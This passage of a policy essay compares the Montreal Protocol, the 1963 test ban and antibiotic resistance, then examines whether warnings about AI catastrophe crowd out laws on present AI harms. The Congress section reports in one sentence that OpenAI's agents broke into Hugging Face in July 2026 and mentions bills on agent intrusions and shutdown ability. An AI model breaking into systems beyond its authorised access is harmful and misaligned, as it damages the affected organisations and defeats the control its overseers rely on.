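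Observation mattered much more after the treaty was signed. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole announced that ozone was lowest exactly where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) was highest. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere, where most people live. Within days DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it would stop making them. In 1990 governments turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their date forward to 1996.

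So negotiators relied mainly on prediction when they agreed to halve CFCs, and on measured ozone loss when they agreed to ban them. A 50% cut would not have been enough, because CFCs would have kept accumulating in the atmosphere. The EPA calculated that stopping the build-up would take a cut of about 85%.

### How countries kept tightening the limits

The Montreal Protocol worked largely because its negotiators expected their numbers to be wrong. It requires a scientific review at least every four years, so nobody has to persuade governments each time that the science deserves another look. The latest review involves hundreds of experts, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Under the agency's timetable, outside reviewers were to read the second drafts in April 2026 and a panel was to go through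 the summary in Geneva in July, with the full report due on 31 December.

Countries can then act on a review without negotiating a new treaty. To make deeper or earlier cuts to a chemical the protocol already covers, they can adopt an "adjustment". They first seek consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after they are notified. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment that each country has to ratify. Governments have used adjustments several times, most importantly in 1990 and 1992, and again in 2007 to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to ozone.

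The protocol also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Without that rule, a country could have refused to join, attracted the CFC factories that other countries were closing, and sold to everyone else. Under the ban, each new member left non-members with fewer places to buy and sell, which made staying out less profitable.

Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and wanted refrigerators. They got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the additional cost of switching. China and India joined only after that. Countries still argue about the fund. The treaty's expert advisory panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which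 $335 million was left over from earlier years. The total is a little over half of the panel's lowest figure and 28% less than the record $965 million that KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports for 2024 to 2026, though the treaty's Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

The United States had unusually good reasons to support the protocol. In 1988 the EPA estimated that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer up to the year 2165. Cass Sunstein, comparing the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, has stressed that the United States would still have gained an estimated $1.4 trillion if no other country had cut CFCs. Estimates that run to 2165 are unlikely to be accurate in detail, but even if the EPA had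 overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would have been worth more than six times its cost.

### The ozone layer since the treaty

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. But since about 2000, the amount of these substances over Antarctica has fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific review expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. A more recent news report, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s, more than 80 years after the Montreal agreement.

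A single year is weak evidence about recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the September bulletin from WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather, because an unusually wide ring of winds around Antarctica enclosed a larger area of very cold air. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. To separate recovery from weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, matched the pattern of ozone change by height and month to the pattern that falling chlorine should produce.

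Scientists have also caught violations. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, though countries had declared almost no production. They used air samples from Korea and Japan to trace emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions fell again. But monitoring stations cover the world unevenly. At the November 2026 meeting, governments discussed building more of them, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on how.

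The treaty also has a loophole for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients in other products. Negotiators exempted them because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that such uses would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found both assumptions wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that use of these ingredients grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. Together, those figures imply emissions roughly 19 times what the negotiators would have expected from the use in 2000. At current rates, the leaks would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years (range 6 to 11).

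### The Kigali Amendment

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. A tonne of CFC-12 warms the planet about 10,000 times as much over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and by 1975 scientists had recognised that CFCs trap heat. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol would be preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five or six times the Kyoto Protocol's reduction target for its first period. Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the Montreal Protocol would avoid about 2.5°C of warming by 2100. Their estimate assumes that CFC use would otherwise have grown by 3% a year all century, which is hard to believe because people would have noticed the increase in sunburn and probably cut their use of CFCs.

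The replacements caused a new problem. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and don't deplete ozone, but like the chemicals they replaced, they trap a lot of heat. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15% a year, mainly because CFCs and HCFCs were being phased out. On 15 October 2016, after seven years of talks, delegates in Rwanda adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the ozone treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), richer countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing ones by 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047, depending on their group.

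Lawyers had to justify using the Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty, to control HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer. They cited its parent agreement, the Vienna Convention, which also covers changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The practical case was easier to make because HFCs came from the same industry as CFCs. The protocol also had reviews and a fund in place, and countries had already used it to phase out chemicals at the point of production.

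By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100, compared with a scenario where HFC emissions nearly triple by 2050. But instruments detect more HFC-23, an especially potent by-product of making refrigerants, than countries' reports can explain. In November, governments responded only by asking for further analysis and encouraging members to share data.

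### Strontium in children's teeth

Fallout from nuclear tests harmed people at the time. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the fishermen died that September. Smaller amounts of debris from such tests spread around the world. The debris included iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity in eight days and so behaves like a flow pollutant. It also included strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half. Strontium-90 is chemically similar to calcium, so it passed from grass to cows, and through their milk into children's bones.

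Parents had no way to detect fallout. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking families for baby teeth, which preserve a record of the strontium a child took in around birth. They eventually collected about 300,000. In 1961 the physician Louise Reiss published early results showing that strontium-90 rose in children born in the first half of the 1950s. Children born in 1963 had roughly 50 times as much as those born in 1950.

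The teeth proved that children had absorbed radioactive strontium, but not that it had harmed them, and nobody could say which children would fall ill. Parents did not need a cancer estimate to object to the strontium. Estimates of the damage from the tests still vary widely. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute calculated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers over Americans' lifetimes.

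The arms race was the future harm. In June 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, the Chicago physicists had warned that other countries would soon build their own and that the competition would be hard to stop. Each side tested to design smaller and more reliable warheads, so a ban on all tests would have slowed the race as well as ending the fallout. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States suspended testing in late 1958 and tried to negotiate one, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the others followed.

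The negotiators could not agree on inspections. A test in the air spreads debris that other countries can detect from thousands of miles away, whereas a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a distant seismometer. In early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. So they banned only the tests they could already monitor. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border.

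### A first step or a substitute

The treaty dealt very well with the present harm. Fallout declined within a few years, even though France and China refused to sign and carried out more than 60 further tests in the atmosphere. China conducted the last of these in 1980.

The treaty had almost no effect on testing itself. The three signatories had exploded about 590 devices by the end of 1963. From 1964 onwards they exploded about 1,200 more, all underground, and tests by other countries bring the underground total since the treaty to nearly 1,400. President Kennedy had promised a vigorous programme of underground testing to win over the military and the Senate, so Washington had reason to expect that testing would continue. The Soviet stockpile also grew, from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

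Supporters had reasons to call the treaty a first step. Its preamble commits the parties to seek an end to all tests. It was the first major agreement to limit nuclear weapons activity, and others followed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It also made it somewhat harder for any country that had signed to develop a first bomb, because testing underground requires more engineering than testing above ground. Kennedy had feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are still only nine.

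The historian Paul Boyer described a drawback of the treaty in his 1984 article *From Activism to Apathy*. In 1959, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem. By 1964 the figure was 16%, and pollsters soon stopped reporting it. Once the fallout was gone, the movement against testing lost the grievance that had brought in so many parents, and the second step took 33 years. On this reading, the treaty removed most of the pressure to address the larger harm by dealing with the visible one.

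The timing fits, but much else changed between 1959 and 1964. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended peacefully, relations between Washington and Moscow improved, and activists soon turned to Vietnam. Boyer himself lists several causes. Parents' anger about strontium had not produced a full ban even at its height, and it is not clear that it ever would have. The two governments disagreed over whether to allow seven inspections or three, and generals opposed either number, so the realistic alternative in 1963 was probably no treaty and more fallout. Both readings may therefore be right, since the partial ban could have been worth signing in 1963 and still have made a complete ban harder to get in 1970.

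An easier way to tighten the treaty could have reduced that drawback, but any amendment needs the consent of all three original signatories. In January 1991 the parties held a conference on turning the partial ban into a complete one. The United States had said in advance that it would block the change, and the conference ended without amending the treaty.

Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, and its worldwide network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors has detected even North Korea's smallest test. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and at the end of 2025 it still lacked nine of those ratifications. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified it; India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed it; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.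 The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999.

Countries have mostly observed the ban even though it has no legal force. North Korea is the only one known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998, most recently in 2017. This restraint looked less secure after October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing again. His energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

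### Medicines that wear out with use

In his Nobel lecture of December 1945, Fleming described an imaginary Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little of it. The surviving bacteria become resistant and infect his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. Fleming thought small doses were the danger. Doctors now know that correct doses breed resistance too, because any antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species.

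The warning came true quickly. At a London hospital, about one in seven samples of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, resisted penicillin in 1946, and more than half did two years later. For a while this hardly mattered, because companies kept finding new antibiotics.

With ozone and nuclear tests, the harmful activity was separate from the thing it damaged, so people could benefit from the ozone layer without depleting it. With antibiotics, curing a patient today reduces the chance of curing a later one. A government can't just ban antibiotic use, because it saves lives, and many people in poor countries still die because they can't get antibiotics at all.

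Farming was the obvious place to start. From the early 1950s, farmers mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed because it made healthy pigs and chickens grow slightly faster. Suppose this adds $1 to the profit on each pig, but the resistance it causes costs society $3. A farmer who stops loses the $1 and gains almost nothing, because her share of the $3 is tiny and her neighbours keep using the drugs.

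In 1969 a British committee under the zoologist Michael Swann recommended that farmers stop using antibiotics that mattered in medicine, such as penicillin and tetracyclines, to promote growth in livestock, and that they get these drugs only on a vet's prescription. The government adopted most of this in 1971. But vets prescribed freely, and feed companies turned to antibiotics that doctors didn't use. One of these was avoparcin, which is chemically similar to vancomycin, a drug that hospitals later relied on when others failed. Bacteria that became resistant to avoparcin were also resistant to vancomycin.

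Sweden banned all growth promoters in 1986, and Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995. Vancomycin resistance in one group of gut bacteria from Danish chickens fell from about 73% of samples in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs it stayed near 20% until farmers also stopped using another drug, tylosin, because the bacteria carried the genes for resisting both drugs on the same piece of DNA. Resistance can therefore be partly reversed, but a government may have to restrict several drugs to reverse resistance to one.

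The European Union banned the last antibiotic growth promoters from January 2006, 37 years after Swann's report. In the Netherlands, vets had prescribed more antibiotics as growth promoters disappeared, which suggests some farmers obtained similar drugs by prescription instead. Total use there fell sharply only after the government set numerical targets for all farm antibiotics. Across 25 European countries, antibiotic sales for farm animals dropped by about half between 2011 and 2022.

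### Deaths from resistance

The fullest estimates of deaths from resistance come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, which published them in *The Lancet* in 2024. It estimates that about 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have lived if the same infection had been treatable. About 4.71 million died that year with a resistant infection that contributed to their death, whether or not they would have survived a treatable one. The project forecasts that these figures will rise to 1.91 million and 8.22 million a year by 2050, and that resistance will cause 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050.

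Such forecasts could be too high or too low. A 2016 British government review's figure of 10 million deaths a year by 2050 was partly a scenario to get ministers' attention. The *Lancet* project also found that deaths from resistance had halved since 1990 among children under five, mostly because fewer of them caught severe infections, but had risen by more than 80% among people over 70. It estimated that better treatment of infections, including wider access to antibiotics, could prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, so a rule that cut antibiotic use everywhere would fail to prevent many of those deaths.

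In September 2024 the UN General Assembly set a target of cutting yearly deaths associated with antimicrobial resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. It also set a target for at least 70% of the antibiotics people take to come from a basic group that is less likely to breed resistance. An early draft called for a 30% cut in the use of antimicrobials in farming, but governments replaced this with a promise to reduce such use "meaningfully", which is too vague to verify. None of the targets is binding.

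New drugs would help, but the market for them works badly. Doctors rightly keep a new antibiotic in reserve, so the company that developed it sells very little. The American firm Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. England has tried paying companies a fixed yearly fee for access to an antibiotic, however much of it doctors use, so that a company at least doesn't lose income when doctors use its drug sparingly.

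### Comparing the three

| | Ozone | Nuclear tests | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of damage | Low until 1985, then high | High for fallout, low for the arms race | High for one patient, but hard to trace to a cause |
| Substitutes | Cheap for spray cans, later available for most uses | Underground tests | Few new drugs, though hygiene and vaccines reduce the need |
| Who had to change | About 20 large producers | Three governments in 1963 | Billions of patients and millions of farmers and doctors |
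| Provision for tightening | Adjustments after regular reviews | Each original signatory had a veto | Voluntary targets |

Ozone rates well in every row, at least after 1985, so any one of the four features could have produced its success, or all of them together. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. Testing whether substitutes matter more than the number of actors would require one harm with good substitutes and millions of actors, and another with poor substitutes and few actors.

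The features also affect one another. DuPont invested heavily in substitutes only when it expected limits on CFCs, so the treaty helped create the alternatives that made the treaty easy to tighten. The outcomes are also not really comparable, because asking a government to replace a propellant is a smaller demand than asking it to stop improving its nuclear weapons. An amendment clause would not have made the Soviet Union and the United States trust each other in 1963.

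Comparisons within each case are more informative, because much else stays the same. In 1978 American officials had the same evidence about CFCs in spray cans and in refrigerators. They banned the use in spray cans, which had a cheap substitute, and left refrigerators alone, which is fairly good evidence that substitutes mattered. In 1963 the same three governments banned nuclear tests in the air, which contaminated milk, but continued testing underground. The visibility of the harm probably explains part of that, but tests in the air were also easier to detect from abroad, and the generals could test underground instead. European governments stopped the use of antibiotics to promote growth, which added a few per cent to a pig's weight, long before they made much progress on prescriptions for people, which may save a life.

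Luck also played a part, which none of these comparisons can measure. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that the chemical industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine in its products. Atom for atom, bromine is about 100 times as destructive to ozone. He thought that with bromine, the world would have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before atmospheric chemists knew enough to explain it.

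## Whether present and future AI harms compete for attention and law

Paul Boyer thought that ending the fallout from nuclear tests had helped Americans forget the arms race. The distraction hypothesis about AI is the reverse, that concern about a future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. This could happen in public opinion, foundations' grants or legislation, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

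### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on public opinion. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third sampled only Americans, and the second was half American and half British. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to select interesting results afterwards.

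In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about the harm AI does now, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

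The catastrophe headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this in the third experiment was weak.

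One result in the second experiment does fit the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. Testing 69 hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false positives on average even if there were no real effects, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The adjusted P value was 0.051, which is just above the threshold but too close to it to dismiss the result.

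The third experiment did not replicate this result. The rated impact of present harms rose by 0.11 points, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. That P value implies that the true effect was plausibly between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which excludes the earlier fall of 0.42. British readers may have reacted differently from American ones, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large effect on readers, but they do not rule out a small one.

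They also don't test whether stories about extinction could distract from present harms by displacing news coverage of them, because the control group read nothing. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction has less space for one about wrongful arrests, so readers might hear less about wrongful arrests even if they care about them as much as ever.

### Opinions and budgets

A survey respondent can rate every problem ten out of ten, but a legislature has limited time to debate them. Suppose a committee has 20 days of hearings a year and spends 12 of them on biased software and surveillance. If it then decides to spend 8 days on AI agents that escape control, it must drop 8 days of hearings on something else, which might be surveillance or rural broadband. The members' opinions about surveillance could stay the same in either case.

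Concern about catastrophe could also lead a legislature to set up a new AI committee, whose staff might then have time for present harms such as biased software. A study in which people read five headlines for a few minutes can't show whether such concern would add to the attention given to present harms or reduce it. Unlike the participants, legislators hear about AI for years from lobbyists, officials and constituents, and most have to answer for what they do.

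More recent polls show that Americans are anxious about AI, but not which harms they have in mind. In September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI. Someone could give either answer because they fear extinction or because they fear for their job.

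The November elections offer slightly better evidence. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Data centres already raise electricity bills and use water, and many voters were evidently still thinking about these local, immediate harms after two months of unusually prominent warnings about catastrophe. However, some voters may have opposed data centres to slow AI down, and the poll asked about AI and data centres in a single question.

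### Searches and grants after the extinction statement

Interest in AI's present harms mostly grew after AI extinction risk became news in the spring of 2023. People searched Google more for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright than they had in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but less for lethal autonomous weapons. After controlling for general interest in AI, more searches about extinction were associated with slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. For most topics, the association was too weak to distinguish from zero.

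Bender and Arvind Narayanan also gained Twitter followers faster than before. Reporters covering the extinction statement needed critics to quote, so the warnings may have increased their opponents' audience.

Foundations also kept funding work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to such work.

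These figures count against the idea that attention or money collapsed. They can't rule out that either would otherwise have grown faster, because ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI. They also end in late 2023, and a foundation may take more than a few months to change its priorities. Data on how major funders have divided their AI budgets each year since then would be more informative.

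Evidence from autumn 2023 is mixed on whether present and future AI harms compete for attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, had room to address bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which removed both kinds of provision. The summit that Britain held a few days after Biden issued the order had four sessions on risks. Three concerned misuse of the most advanced AI, loss of control and similar dangers, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if the others do the work, but in a programme with only four sessions, one subject can displace another.

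### What governments have enacted

The main laws in the European Union and the United States do not fit neatly with the idea that concern about catastrophe has crowded out present harms. If it had, we would expect few new laws on present harms since 2023, or at least that they would come later than laws on the most capable models.

| Kind of harm | Law | Adopted | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
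| Fabricated intimate images | US Take It Down Act | May 2025 | May 2025 for publishers, May 2026 for platforms |
| | EU ban, added to the AI Act | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Chatbots that harm children or other vulnerable users | California SB 243 | October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| | New York S9051B | October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Social scoring, harmful manipulation and similar practices | Prohibitions in the EU AI Act | June 2024 | 2 February 2025 |
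| Unfair decisions on jobs, credit and public benefits | High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
| Faulty AI in regulated products such as medical devices | High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | June 2024 | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) |
| Severe harm from the most capable models | Duties on general-purpose models in the EU AI Act | June 2024 | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
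| | California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| | New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

The last three laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, for example, covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced models, SB 315.

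The categories in the table overlap. The EU requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. These requirements are unrelated to catastrophe. Only developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks.

California's record in 2025 counts against a strict version of the distraction hypothesis. In a single session, its legislature passed SB 53 and SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to respond safely to users who express suicidal thoughts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September and SB 243 on 13 October. New York has also adopted the RAISE Act and a chatbot law for children within a year.

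### Why the laws on images and chatbots were quick

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Senators introduced it in June 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it eleven months after its introduction.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to simplify the AI Act, and legislators added a ban on AI systems that make fabricated intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, thought the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem. He decided to target the technology instead of "reprimanding platforms".

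The ban is narrow. As William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains, a company may not sell a system that is intended to produce such pictures, or one that predictably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that sells an ordinary image generator can therefore comply by filtering its output and dealing with reported misuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

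Fabricated images have most of the features that make governments act on a harm, and hardly anyone will defend the product in public. Some legislators are victims. Entrevue reports that a German think tank linked 50 members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography.

Chatbots that harm children have similar features. Maria Raine's son Adam died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot "coached" him, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). In September 2026, she held his photograph at an event for California's new child-safety laws. One of these laws requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) describes the New York law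 that followed in October, which bars chatbots from claiming human feelings, flattering children or encouraging them to keep conversations secret, among other things.

Both states acted during the autumn's warnings about catastrophe. This is weaker evidence against distraction than it appears, because California's legislators had done most of their work on the bills before the loudest warnings began. Any effect on new bills would appear in the next session.

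How quickly the law responded also depends on the date from which the delay is measured. Legislators dealt with fabricated images quickly once they had a bill, but women had been complaining about the images for years. Deepfake pornography began to spread in 2017, and the first US federal law against publishing it came more than seven years later. EU duties on general-purpose models applied less than three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

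### Why Europe's rules on hiring and credit were slow

The sequence of events in Europe seems to fit the distraction hypothesis much better. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the proposal centred on duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and it contained no special duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those later, largely in response to ChatGPT. Yet the general-purpose duties applied first, in August 2025. The high-risk duties for hiring and credit were due a year later, but in July 2026 legislators postponed them by another 16 months, so they will be among the last of the Act's rules to apply.

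But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the duties, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national governments that were slow to set up enforcement authorities, not to concerns about catastrophe. Without the standards, a company that sells hiring software knows that it must control bias but has no agreed way to show that it has done so. According to the law, keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

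The duties on general-purpose models were easier to start. They mainly affect a few large developers, who deal with a single EU office, and outside experts drafted a code of practice for these developers in less than a year. The high-risk duties affect far more companies and need authorities in 27 countries. The gap in enforcement was also smaller than the gap in start dates, because the Commission could not fine general-purpose model developers until August 2026.

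These reasons are plausible, but governments do not always give their real ones. European companies had complained that the AI Act would put them behind American and Chinese rivals, and a government that wants to give them more time can use a late standard as an excuse. Both explanations can be true, and neither requires anyone to have been thinking about extinction.

The postponement will probably have effects for longer than 16 months. Under the AI Act, the high-risk duties do not apply to a system whose design was already on the market when they took effect, unless the design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same program to new employers in 2030 without meeting those duties. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Under the old timetable, a company would have had to start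 selling by August 2026 to get this exemption. Companies revise their software often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it gives them a reason to describe their revisions as minor.

In the United States, Colorado also postponed a broad law on automated decisions, which it passed in 2024 and which was due to apply from February 2026. New rules in Colorado and California are now due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. Laws on hiring and credit have therefore been delayed in places with quite different institutions, which suggests that the subject itself is difficult.

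Delaying the high-risk duties also leaves a smaller gap than delaying the ban on fabricated images would have. An employer whose software rejects women because they are women may already be breaking equality law in Europe and the United States. Victims often lack the evidence to prove it because they can't see how the software works. The high-risk duties would help by making companies keep records and test their data for bias.

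### Congress since September 2026

When Congress returned from summer recess on 14 September, the House had four working days left before the election campaign. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development two days before Congress returned. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that the US would lose the race with China if it adopted emergency rules, while another House Republican called for a special session. Some Democrats wanted to ban superintelligent AI, and others wanted only safety reviews and reporting. Congress passed nothing on AI before the campaign.

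*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take over in January 2027. They will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. They would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto if every member voted.

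The bills before Congress deal with both present and future harms. Members have proposed rules on data centres, help for workers whose jobs change, liability for AI agents that break into computers, and several ways to control advanced models. One bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Another, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Crowell & Moring's summary shows that members are still proposing bills on other subjects alongside those on catastrophe. But members can introduce bills easily, so the bills they spend time on are better evidence of their priorities than the bills they propose.

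By early December, the bills that had moved furthest dealt with permits, electricity costs and chip exports rather than catastrophe. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and electricity costs that would protect households from paying for data centres. Congressional leaders also agreed to attach three bills restricting the sale of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). They had been working on these bills for months, and a spy scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia helped bring about the agreement. The chip bills are mainly about national security. They could slow the development of dangerous models in China, but their supporters would want them even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe.

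Present harms do not always lead to federal law either, even when the victims are children and protecting them is popular. Both chambers considered bills on minors online during 2026, but Congress enacted none, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026).

The strongest sign of competition is a dispute over congressional committees. Responsibility for AI is split among committees on commerce, energy, national security and other subjects. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes Senator Chris Van Hollen's proposal for a joint panel of both chambers, which would develop proposals across policy areas while the existing committees worked on near-term bills. This would give broader problems their own staff and hearing time. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders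 were lobbying against a select panel in the House to protect their own jurisdiction. Schumer, who beat Van Hollen in the vote for Senate leader on 1 December, had not taken a position.

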